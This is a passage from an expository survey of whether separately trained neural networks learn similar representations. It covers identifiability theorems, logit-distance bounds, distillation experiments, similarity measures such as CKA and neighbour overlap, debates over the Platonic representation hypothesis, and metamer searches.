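Suppose a second network, with embedding e′ and unembedding u′, gives the same probabilities. Then e(x)·(u(y) − u(y₀)) must equal e′(x)·(u′(y) − u′(y₀)) for every y. Each output gives one equation for the M numbers in e(x), and M equations in independent directions determine them. The solution is e(x) = T e′(x), where the matrix T depends only on the unembeddings, so it is the same for every input.

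T is the same translation for every x, and its error is zero. The guarantee covers every pair of networks that meets the conditions and every input on which their predictions match, so it is worst-case over both learners and inputs. The two networks need the same outputs and the same M, but they can have different architectures below the last layer.

The result also means that if a linear probe can read a concept from one network, a linear probe can read it equally well from the other. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in e(x). Since e(x) = T e′(x), some weighted sum of the numbers in e′(x) gives the same value.

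### Directions that do not affect the output

The proof assumes the diversity condition, which is that the embeddings and the differences between unembeddings each span all M dimensions. This requires more outputs than dimensions. The language model GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and on the order of a thousand dimensions, so it has enough outputs. An image classifier with ten classes can meet the condition only if its last representation has nine dimensions or fewer.

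*All or None* (2024) gives an example of what can happen otherwise. A network has two-dimensional embeddings and three outputs, with unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first number is the same for all three, so the first coordinate of the embedding adds the same amount to every logit and has no effect on the probabilities. A second network can add a rapid wave to that coordinate and still make the same predictions, although no linear map relates the two representations. A network could also use such a coordinate to store a concept that the other network lacks, and nobody could tell from the outputs.

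The theorem also covers only the last representation before the output, whereas researchers often probe earlier layers. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the theory to these layers, showing that their representations are nearly identifiable up to rigid transformations, such as rotations. The size of the error depends on how much the later layers stretch or shrink the distances between representations. If those layers map two very different representations to almost the same output, the output gives little information about which one produced it.

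### Nearly equal predictions

Separately trained networks almost never make exactly equal predictions, so the theorem matters in practice only if networks with similar predictions also have similar representations. The usual measure of how close the predictions are is the KL divergence between the two networks' probabilities, averaged over inputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen et al., 2025) proves that a small KL divergence does not guarantee similar representations.

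Their counterexample is easiest to picture in two dimensions. In the first network, the unembeddings of several outputs lie at equal intervals round a circle. Each input's embedding points closer to the correct output's unembedding than to any other, so the inputs form one cluster per output. In the second network, the outputs are shuffled round the circle and each cluster moves with its output. Every embedding keeps its length and its angle to the correct output's unembedding, so both networks give the same top answer to every input. But unless the shuffle is a rotation or reflection, some clusters now have different neighbours. An invertible linear map of the plane can rotate, stretch or reflect the circle, but it cannot change which directions lie next to each other, so no such map can turn one arrangement into the other.

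The two networks differ mainly in the probabilities they assign to wrong answers. If the shuffle moves "cat" from beside "dog" to beside "truck", the first network's second choice for a photograph of a cat may be "dog", while the second network's is "truck". Lengthening all the unembeddings, without changing the embeddings, makes both networks more confident in the right answer. The gap in score between the right answer and a wrong one grows in proportion to the length, so the probability of the wrong answer shrinks exponentially. The KL divergence weights each output's log-ratio by its probability. Because the log-ratios grow at most in proportion to the length while the probabilities of wrong answers shrink exponentially, the divergence goes to zero.

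Nielsen and her co-authors built such a pair and measured it at several lengths. The mean canonical correlation in the table measures how well linear maps can line up the two sets of embeddings, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

| Length of the unembeddings | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
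| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The KL divergence falls by almost four orders of magnitude, while the correlation stays near 0.001.

The translation error here is large on typical inputs, which is worse than the failures on rare inputs in earlier examples, such as the faulty sensors. The KL divergence is still small because the networks' disagreement is about improbable outputs, which get almost no weight in the average. So near-perfect agreement in predictions does not guarantee that representations converge, even on average.

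The same construction applies to training. If every training input has a single correct label, two networks can both reach a loss arbitrarily close to zero while their representations remain far from linearly related. A similar problem arises for language models, since all but a few next tokens have negligible probability after most texts.

### Ten image classifiers

Nielsen and her co-authors also trained ten classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In every run, trucks ended up next to automobiles and cats next to dogs. The positions of the other classes varied more. Airplanes and birds, for example, were neighbours in five runs but had frogs between them in four others. The researchers suggest that some classes look so similar that separating them would hurt performance, while the rest can go in several equally good places.

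In one run, trucks lie between automobiles and ships in the network's embedding, and in another they lie between automobiles and horses. The two networks have test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings is only 0.55.

However, the KL divergence between them is about 1.1, more than in the first row of the table. The two networks perform equally well overall but make quite different predictions. They illustrate the mechanism, since training can evidently produce shuffled clusters, but they don't show that networks with nearly equal predictions can have different representations. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten classes. Each class has only two neighbours when the classes are arranged round a circle, whereas a network with hundreds of dimensions could place a class near many others at once.

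### Giving unlikely outputs more weight

The 2025 paper repairs the guarantee with the log-likelihood variance distance, which compares log-probabilities without weighting them by probability. For each output, one puts the two networks' log-probabilities on a common scale, takes their difference, and computes the standard deviation of this difference over inputs. The distance is the largest such value over the outputs, along with similar terms for the unembeddings. For the shuffled networks, it stays at about 1.32 at every length, even as their confidence grows.

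If this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity between the representations, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. The factor 2M comes from the M equations in the proof of linear identifiability. Each equation contains two log-probabilities, so its error is at most 2ε, and combining all M gives 2Mε. The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions but 0.0005 for a thousand. The CIFAR-10 classifiers had only two dimensions and were still too far apart for the bound to apply.

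Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, propose a simpler measure. Shift each network's logits so that they average zero for every input, and write z(x) and z′(x) for the two resulting lists. The squared logit distance is

D² = the mean over inputs of ‖z(x) − z′(x)‖².

An output with a probability of one in a billion counts as much here as the most likely one. The mean canonical correlation is provably at least 1 − D²/(Mμ), where μ is the smallest variance of the first network's logits along any of its M dimensions. The bound is weak when the logits barely vary along one of those dimensions.

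They also prove that if a linear probe reads a concept from one network, then some linear probe on the other network gives nearly the same probabilities for it, with a KL divergence of at most D² times a constant. The constant depends on how large the probe's weights are when written as a combination of unembeddings.

### How little a small KL divergence controls

The logit distance limits the KL divergence, since D² is always at least twice as large. The reverse holds only if both networks give every output a probability of at least some τ, with τ below 1/3. In that case,

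D² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL.

For τ = 0.00001, log τ is about −11.5 and its square is about 132.5. Multiplying by 4 and dividing by 0.00001 gives a constant of about 53 million. A KL divergence of 0.0001, the smallest in the table, would guarantee only that D² is below about 5,300. The KL divergence would have to be less than about 0.00000002 for the bound to guarantee that D² is below 1.

The constant is probably much larger for real language models, because this value of τ is generous. A model with 50,000 tokens that gave each one a probability of at least 0.00001 would use half of its total probability to meet this minimum. For τ = 10⁻⁹, the constant is about 1.7 trillion.

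The bound may be somewhat loose, but Nielsen and colleagues show that the division by τ is unavoidable. Suppose one network gives an output a probability of 0.00002, the other gives it 0.00001, and a second output has the remaining probability. The squared difference in log-probability for the first output is 0.48, more than 100,000 times the KL divergence of about 0.000004. Switching to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which fixed the resampling theorem for natural latents, does not help.

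The trouble comes from this way of measuring predictions, and approximate training does not always cause it. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) analyses a different training objective, which pulls the representations of related inputs together while keeping the representation equally spread out in all directions. The theorem assumes a simple world whose true variables follow a Gaussian distribution. Let δ be the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum, ε the departure from an equal spread, and ρ the correlation between the true variables of related inputs. Then the mean squared distance between the learned representation and a rotated copy of the true variables is at most

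E + (ε + E)², where E = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)).

If ρ is 0.5 and both δ and ε are 0.01, this comes to about 0.021. If two learners are both within this distance of the truth, the mean squared distance between them is at most 0.084 after a suitable rotation. Here a small shortfall in training causes only a small difference in representation, though the assumptions are strong and the guarantee again holds on average over inputs.

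### Whether a student network keeps its teacher's concepts

The choice of distance matters in practice for distillation, where developers train one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The standard method minimises the KL divergence between their output distributions. Nielsen and colleagues compared it with two alternatives, which minimise either the absolute or the squared differences between the networks' logits. They trained five teachers on each of three datasets, then used each method to train five students per teacher.

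The most informative dataset is SUB, which contains 38,400 generated images of birds from 33 species. Each image also has a label for one of 33 attributes, such as crest colour. The researchers trained the teachers on both species and attributes, so that a linear probe could recover the attributes from the teachers' ten-dimensional embeddings. They trained the students only on the teachers' species outputs. The table gives results on held-out images.

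| Network | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy of a linear probe | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher | KL divergence from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

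The student trained on KL divergence recognises species slightly better than its teacher, but a linear probe for attributes does little better on it than chance, which is 0.03. Species accuracy alone would not reveal this loss. The students trained on logits keep most of the attribute information, even though they never saw an attribute label. The 33 logits are more than enough to determine the ten numbers in the teacher's embedding, so a student that matches all of them, including those of very unlikely species, must reproduce that embedding, with its attribute information, up to a linear map.

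The researchers varied the size of the students' embeddings. The student trained on KL divergence matched the teacher's species accuracy with only three dimensions, but its attribute accuracy hardly improved between two dimensions and ten. The students trained on logits needed six dimensions to match the teacher's species accuracy, and their attribute accuracy rose considerably as their embeddings grew.

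On SUB, the student trained on KL divergence ended up further from its teacher than the others did, even in KL divergence. Its predictions were therefore not especially close to the teacher's, so the result does not directly demonstrate the counterexample. The other two datasets are more informative. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, all three kinds of student had a KL divergence of about 1.3 from the teacher, but the mean canonical correlation was 0.52 for the student trained on KL divergence and about 0.77 for the other two. The logit methods thus gave more similar representations at about the same KL divergence, although 1.3 is far from a close match.

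The third dataset is artificial, with seven classes arranged in spirals. Every network reached 99.9% accuracy, and the student trained on KL divergence came within 0.046 of its teacher on that measure, yet the correlation between their embeddings was only 0.58. Of the three datasets, this result is the closest to what the theorem describes. The students trained on logits had a correlation of 0.999 with their teacher's embeddings, but they were also closer to the teacher in KL divergence, at 0.006 or less.

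If a teacher's scores for unlikely outputs are mostly noise, a student trained to match its logits will learn the noise. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tried the method on language models, which have large vocabularies and so should fit the theory better than most image classifiers. It is unclear how much of a language model's ranking of 50,000 mostly implausible next tokens is worth copying.

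### Possible learners and typical learners

Nielsen and her co-authors constructed their counterexample by hand: a pair of networks with nearly equal predictions and dissimilar representations. It refutes a guarantee for every learner but doesn't show how often training produces such a pair.

The 2025 paper also reports an experiment on trained networks. The researchers trained small classifiers on points in a plane, where each class was a slice of a disc and the slice opposite. They used widths from 16 to 256 units per layer, with 20 random seeds for each width, and kept only networks with accuracy above 90%. As width increased, the mean and spread of the log-likelihood variance distance between networks fell, and their representations became more similar. The trend held for 4, 6, 10 and 18 classes.

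So wider networks tend to be more alike, at least on this task. This is a claim about typical learners. The 20 runs make only ten independent pairs, which are too few to learn much from about unusual learners.

The two findings are compatible. The theorem implies that low loss alone cannot explain why trained networks resemble each other, so something else about training must contribute. Visual similarity between classes may be one factor, since similar-looking classes ended up side by side in every CIFAR-10 run. Nielsen and colleagues mention the early phase of training as another. Researchers have also found considerable similarity between large trained networks, but they measured it on typical data and in the networks that people happen to have trained. A guarantee about the next training run would require a theory of which representations training tends to produce, and neither paper offers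 one.

### The logit distance is still an average over inputs

The logit distance corrects the weighting of outputs but not the weighting of inputs, so a rare region of inputs still barely affects the average. On SUB, the student trained on squared logit differences had a logit distance D of about 32, so D² was about 1,000. If the student's logits were 1,000 away from the teacher's on one input in a million, D² would increase by only 1, or about 0.1%.

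The proof of linear identifiability works one input at a time, so in principle it can give a guarantee for each input. If the M log-ratios of the two networks on an input x differ by a vector of norm at most η, then e(x) and T e′(x) are at most η/σ apart. Here σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of unembedding differences, which measures how far the unembeddings spread in their narrowest direction. If η is small for every input in a set X, so is the translation error, provided that σ is not too small. This would be convergence for every learner in the family and every input in X. But it requires the two networks' log-ratios to nearly agree on every input in X, including untested ones, and an average over a test set cannot establish that.

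## Measuring agreement on typical data

Theorems show which differences between learners are possible. To find out how similar trained networks actually are, researchers compare them on samples of typical data. They find substantial agreement, but the amount depends on the measure, the layers compared and even the sample size.

### How a similarity score works

To compare two networks, researchers feed both the same n inputs and record the activations of one layer in each. Since the units of different networks do not correspond, researchers measure how similar the activations for different inputs are within each network, then check whether the pattern of similarities is the same in both.

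Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) does this with inner products. After subtracting each network's average representation, let K_ij be the inner product of the first network's representations of inputs i and j, and let L_ij be the same for the second network. Then

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²),

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. A score of 1 means that a rotation and a change of scale turn one representation into the other, so the translation error on the sample is zero. A score of 0 means that the two patterns are unrelated.

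Nearest-neighbour overlap uses less information. Let N_f(i) be the k inputs that network f places closest to input i, and N_g(i) the k inputs that network g places closest to it. Then

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_f(i) ∩ N_g(i)| / k.

Each photograph is scored by the fraction of its nearest neighbours that two networks share, and the overlap is the mean of these scores. If the networks share four of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours, that photograph scores 0.4. The overlap depends only on the order of the distances, so stretching all the large distances in one network would change CKA but not the overlap.

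Each formula reduces a whole sample to one number, and very different patterns of agreement can produce the same number.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their training objectives, data and types of input differ. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are two kinds of shadow of the same world.

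They first compared 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs of places, measuring how much each photograph's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between networks. Networks that could solve more of 19 other image classification tasks were more similar to each other. However, most of the networks came from earlier experiments with many different natural and synthetic image collections, so competence probably varied along with training data.

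Their second test compared vision networks with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The vision network received the picture and the language model the caption. For each pair of networks, Huh and colleagues tried every combination of layers and kept the highest score. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision networks, but the overlap reached only about 0.16, or 1.6 neighbours out of ten. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01, so the best score is well above chance but far below full agreement. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

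They first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend. They preferred comparing neighbours partly because it may not matter exactly how similar a network finds two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

They also give a theoretical argument, set in an idealised world where every picture and every caption corresponds to exactly one event. A contrastive learner is trained to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data, the inner product of its representations of observations a and b becomes, up to a constant,

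log [P(a and b occur together) / (P(a) × P(b))].

These probabilities are properties of the events, so a learner that sees only pictures and one that sees only captions arrive at the same inner products. In that world, the result holds for every such learner and every input. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, which violates the main assumption. Consistent with this, Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions raised the overlap.

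### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) showed that network size alone can raise similarity scores. If two unrelated representations have d dimensions each and vary equally in all of them, their CKA on n inputs is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, this gives 0.5 for 1,024 dimensions and 0.89 for 8,192. Real representations vary mostly along a few directions, which lowers these scores but does not eliminate the inflation. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) also found in simulations that CKA scores depended strongly on sample size and dimension, and that some unrelated representations appeared almost perfectly aligned.

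Larger networks usually have wider layers, so their CKA would rise even if they had nothing in common. They also have more layers, so a search for the best-matching pair is more likely to find a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the data. They assign the captions to the pictures at random, repeat the whole calculation, including the search over layers, and do this many times. If c is roughly the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed and s is the real score, the calibrated score is

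(s − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if s is below c.

They applied the calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language networks on the same 1,024 captioned pictures. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on their overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They caution that similarity has no true scale, so they can report a lack of evidence for global convergence but cannot rule it out.

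### Shared relations and shared distances

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis? Structure over Geometry* that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores the size of distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on that size. They argue that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

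To measure global relations without distances, they use the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs, after the same calibration, this share also rose with capability. Its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

They then added distances. Each shared neighbour or link counts for less if the two networks disagree about its length, with a weight of

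exp(−|log(D_f / D_g)| / τ),

where D_f and D_g are the two networks' distances on a common scale. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. The table shows how much of the original agreement remains.

| τ | Weight if the distances differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

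A stricter test always gives lower scores, so the decline alone is not surprising. More importantly, the rise in scores with capability also flattened at both scales.

The neighbour-overlap figures are very close to τ/(τ + 0.16), as expected if the log-ratio of the distances were exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.16. Two networks that share a neighbour would then typically disagree about its distance by around a sixth. This is a fairly small disagreement, but distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway, so it is weak evidence that the networks share a geometry.

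### What would settle the disagreement

The two papers agree that neighbours converge and that distances converge much less. They disagree about global structure. Gröger and colleagues find little evidence that it converges, while You and colleagues find that global relations converge. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt both conclusions.

The spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If that link were missing, adding it and removing a longer one would shorten the tree. In the networks that Shi and colleagues studied, these nearest-neighbour links make up about 88% of the links that two trees share. Tree overlap is therefore mostly neighbour overlap with k = 1, which helps explain the correlation of 0.968. The trees also share more of the other links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues did not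 establish that the number of these other shared links grows with network size.

Calibration can also overcorrect CKA scores, especially for bigger networks. The chance level of CKA depends on how many directions a layer varies in, so it differs between layers. When the search for the best layers is run on shuffled data, it tends to select those with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that gave the real score. For the first LLaMA family of language models, calibration changed the size trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared layers fixed in advance, either in the middle or at the end of the language models, the trend kept its sign after calibration. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

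Two measurements would help settle it. Researchers could count only the tree links that are not nearest-neighbour links and test whether their overlap grows with capability across many model families. They could also compare the order of all distances in two networks at fixed layers, a global measure that does not depend on the size of the distances. If both rose with capability, You and colleagues would be right about global relations. If both stayed flat while neighbour overlap kept rising, the Aristotelian hypothesis would be better supported.

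### Larger samples

All these vision-language comparisons used about a thousand captioned pictures. A picture's ten nearest neighbours are then the closest 1% of the others, and some may have little to do with it. Two networks can share neighbours just because the sample contains no better matches. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding more candidates. The overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. In the larger set, a car's nearest neighbour in the vision network might be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it might be a caption about the same model of car.

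As Shi and colleagues point out, the overlap falls partly because matching ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer test than matching ten out of 1,024. When Koepke and colleagues set k, the number of neighbours, to 1% of the sample, the overlap stayed stable. But pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 with millions of candidates, so substantial overlap is possible even on the finer test. This suggests that vision and language networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

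Koepke and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between all the distances in two networks, using photographs with long captions. The correlation between vision and language networks was only 51–58% of that between vision networks. For CKA, which depends mainly on the few directions of greatest variation, the ratio was 83–92%. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to around 100–250 words. In a separate test on the original 1,024 pictures, recent language models with better reasoning scores did not show the further increase in overlap that the 2024 trend predicted.

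### Differences between individual inputs

Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, introduced a score for each input, called pointwise normalised kernel alignment (PNKA):

PNKA(i) = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²).

This looks like CKA, except that i is fixed and the sums run only over j. The score therefore measures whether two networks place input i in the same position relative to the other inputs.

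Kolling and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Such pairs typically have a CKA above 0.9. Yet of 10,000 test images, about 710 had a PNKA below 0.85, and the networks' predictions disagreed most on these images. They then altered 10% of the test images in various ways, including small adversarial changes computed to mislead one of the networks. The altered images had lower PNKA than the unaltered ones.

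Two networks can get a high score even if they disagree completely on some inputs. Suppose they agree perfectly on 99% of a sample and not at all on the other 1%. The chance that two randomly chosen inputs are both from the 99% is 0.99², or about 98%, so CKA is about 0.98 if the inner products for all other pairs are unrelated but of similar size. The neighbour overlap is also about 0.98, because inputs in the 1% contribute almost nothing and each of the other inputs loses about 1% of its neighbours. Networks that disagree completely on only 100 of 10,000 images would thus have a higher CKA than the 0.9 or so that ordinary training runs can have.

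An image's PNKA score depends on which other images are in the sample. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, avoid this by fitting a rotation for each network on one set of images and measuring agreement on new ones. This measure is close to the translation error defined earlier. They compared 21 vision networks on 5,000 new images. After rotation, one network's representation of an image was closest to another network's representation of the same image 64% to 87% of the time, depending on the network.

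The networks agreed least on ambiguous, cluttered or atypical images. When networks within one group disagreed about an image, networks within very different groups tended to disagree about it too, but this pattern was largely absent in untrained networks. This suggests that disagreement on typical data comes partly from the images themselves and not just from chance differences in training.

The choice of images also affects comparisons between vision and language. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, sorted the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures by how much four vision networks disagreed about them. The pictures with the least disagreement had up to twice as much vision-language alignment as those with the most. Removing the quarter with the most disagreement raised the score for every pair of networks. Samples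 that all look typical could therefore give quite different results.

Disagreement is also somewhat predictable. When Hosseini and colleagues left out one of four vision networks, the disagreement among the other three correlated at 0.21 to 0.43 with how far the fourth was from their consensus. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) describes a predictor that estimates, from a single network's representation of an input, how much other networks will agree on it. Such a predictor could flag doubtful inputs for a person to check, but it could also help an attacker find them.

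### Variation between training runs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* that typical data can be misleading even when the learners are nearly identical. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier.

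All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. Two runs gave the same answer on 93.1% of examples on average, so they disagreed on about 7%, less than half their error rate of about 16%. We would expect the disagreement and error rates to be about equal for independent runs of the kind discussed earlier. These runs were probably so alike because they shared a copy of BERT.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a diagnostic test designed to expose models that rely on shortcuts. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences contain the same words. On examples of this kind, the runs' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%. The sentences are short and grammatical, and nobody had tailored them to any particular run.

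*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among these runs that scored almost the same on the standard test. One group made some use of grammar, while the other mostly treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words. The groups also occupied separate regions of low training loss, so they had found different solutions to the same task.

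BERT is now very old, and a current model would handle these sentences easily. The closest recent counterpart is a pair of theorems by Shi and colleagues about which kinds of agreement are reliable across runs. The first concerns a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. As with the inner-product networks discussed earlier, the data determine the representation only up to an invertible linear map V.

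Shi and colleagues prove that under an idealised form of gradient descent, the starting weights determine how much V stretches distances. Two runs from independent starting weights will then almost certainly have a CKA below 1, even with more data. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, removes this difference because it gives all the best solutions the same distances. So a routine training choice that has little effect on the outputs can determine whether two runs share a geometry.

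The second theorem covers two contrastive learners with different training objectives. In a simplified setting with enough data, they agree on the order of all distances but not on their sizes, much as You and colleagues found. Experiments on the simple models that the theorems describe confirmed the main predictions of both. However, results for trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions contradicted several predictions, so it is unclear how far the theory applies to large models.

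### Which reading the evidence supports

These measurements support only one of the four readings, convergence on average over both learners and inputs. They support it well for networks that take the same type of input. Between vision and language networks, they support only convergence in coarse structure, since an overlap of 0.16 is far from a small average error.

Even the average over learners is less certain than it would be with 204 independent comparisons, because the 204 vision-language pairs combine just 12 language models with 17 vision networks. Developers also chose which of these models to release, so they are not random draws from a training process. The BERT experiment comes much closer to random draws. None of its 100 runs scored below 80% on the standard test, so one can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of further runs would. This bound applies only to accuracy on one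 test for one training procedure.

The same experiment counts against the claim that typical learners agree on every input, if the stated set of inputs includes the sentences with subject and object swapped. Accuracy on those sentences varied widely between runs, and two runs with different accuracy must disagree on at least one sentence. These measurements cannot show that every capable learner agrees, even on average inputs, because a sample of networks cannot rule out a rare exception. Most of these researchers also did not deliberately search for the inputs on which networks differ most.

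## Searching for inputs on which learners disagree

A random sample rarely contains the inputs on which two learners disagree most, so researchers search for them by optimisation. For any picture, a computer can calculate how a slight change in each pixel would change a network's activations. It can then alter the picture in small steps, often thousands of them, to bring the activations closer to whatever the researcher wants.

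### Representation inversion

Suppose two networks, f and g, both recognise a photograph of a dog. Representation inversion starts from a different picture, often random noise, and adjusts its pixels until f's representation of it almost exactly matches f's representation of the photograph. The resulting picture, called a metamer for f, may look nothing like a dog. The researcher then shows it to g or to a person. If g's abstraction drops the same information as f's, g should also treat the metamer as the dog.

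Many different pictures can be metamers of the same photograph, so it matters which one the search finds. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, used two kinds. Let x be the photograph and x′ the picture under construction. To make an arbitrary metamer, they start from random pixels and minimise

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖.

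This search has no information about g, so it ends at a more or less random metamer of f. To make an adversarial metamer, they instead minimise

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ − ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖,

which holds f's representation in place while pushing g's as far away as possible. Arbitrary metamers thus give an average over the pictures that f cannot tell apart, while adversarial ones approximate the worst case. The two terms trade off against each other, so one has to check afterwards that the picture still matches for f.

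Metamers also remove an ambiguity in the translation error. A large error on a strange input could mean only that the translation T does not extrapolate that far. But if x′ is an exact metamer, f(x′) equals f(x), so every possible T gives the same result for both pictures. It follows that

‖T(f(x)) − g(x)‖ + ‖T(f(x′)) − g(x′)‖ ≥ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖.

If g represents the two pictures very differently, every translation from f to g has a large error on at least one of them. Real metamers match only approximately, so a translation that greatly magnifies tiny differences could still have a small error on both.

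### Two training runs of the same network

Nanda and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet18s, which are small image classifiers, on the photographs in CIFAR-10. The two networks in a pair differed only in their random starting weights. Some pairs had ordinary training and others had adversarial training, in which each step finds a small change to the image that greatly increases the network's error, then trains the network to label the changed image correctly.

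For each pair of networks, the researchers made metamers of 1,000 images for one network and showed them to the other. They used CKA to compare the second network's representations of the metamers and the originals. A score near 1 means the second network represents the two similarly. The table gives two figures where the result depends on which network the metamers were made for.

| | Two ordinary networks | Two adversarially trained networks |
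|---|---|---|
| CKA between the networks on ordinary images | 0.967 | 0.937 |
| Score on arbitrary metamers | 0.605 and 0.562 | 0.934 and 0.939 |
| Same predicted class on arbitrary metamers | 52% and 35% | 89% and 90% |
| Score on adversarial metamers | 0.085 and 0.064 | 0.096 and 0.078 |

On ordinary images, the two ordinary networks look slightly more alike than the two adversarially trained ones. On arbitrary metamers, the adversarially trained pair looks much more alike. On adversarial metamers, every score falls below 0.1, so adversarial training makes two networks agree about most of each other's metamers but has almost no effect on their agreement about the worst ones.

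Nanda and colleagues found that all pairs of networks had adversarial scores close to zero. They considered the score too pessimistic to be useful for comparing networks, and used arbitrary metamers for the rest of their work. That is sensible for ranking networks, but for worst-case convergence the near-zero scores are the main result. These networks came from ordinary training runs, unlike the shuffled clusters that Nielsen and her co-authors built by hand. So typical networks of this kind do not agree on every input, at least if the inputs include arbitrary patterns of pixels.

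The two ordinary classifiers nearly agree on typical data, but a search finds inputs on which they disagree. This counts against Wentworth's suggestion that natural abstractions are discrete. The reply that such classifiers are too narrow is reasonable for a ResNet18, but it becomes less convincing with each broader system that fails in the same way.

Agreement also depends on direction. When Nanda and colleagues paired an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one, the ordinary network gave the same answer as its partner on 56% of the partner's metamers, but the adversarially trained network did so on only 14% of the ordinary network's metamers. In the extreme case, a network that represents every input identically would represent any other network's metamers identically to the originals, but almost no other network would do this for the first network's metamers. This is another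 reason to define the translation error as the larger of the errors in the two directions.

The score of about 0.94 also seems to require the same training recipe. The researchers compared ResNet18s trained with three adversarial training methods. The networks had similar accuracy and resistance to attack, but scores between networks trained by different methods were mostly around 0.5, so networks can evidently resist the same attacks while ignoring different changes to their inputs.

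### What people make of a network's metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested people in the same way. They made metamers for networks that recognise objects and networks that recognise spoken words. Each search started from white noise and matched the original input's activations at one stage of the network. Later stages then matched automatically, because they receive no other information, but earlier stages could differ. The researchers kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far better than those of randomly paired inputs matched each other, and the network gave the metamer and the original the same label.

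In the main vision experiment, 22 people sorted natural images and metamers from five standard networks into 16 categories. Another 21 people did the same for five networks trained on larger datasets. In the hearing experiment, 20 people listened to two-second clips and chose which of 793 words was spoken in the middle. The effects were very large despite the small groups.

Metamers from early stages resembled the originals, and people recognised them easily. People's recognition fell with each later stage and was close to chance for the last ones, where most metamers looked or sounded like noise to them. The networks still recognised their own metamers as reliably as natural images and sounds. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, so the labels did not cause this difference.

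This was a lenient test. Feather and colleagues asked only whether people would put a metamer in the same category as the original. They did not ask whether people could tell the two apart, since a person might notice details that don't matter for the task.

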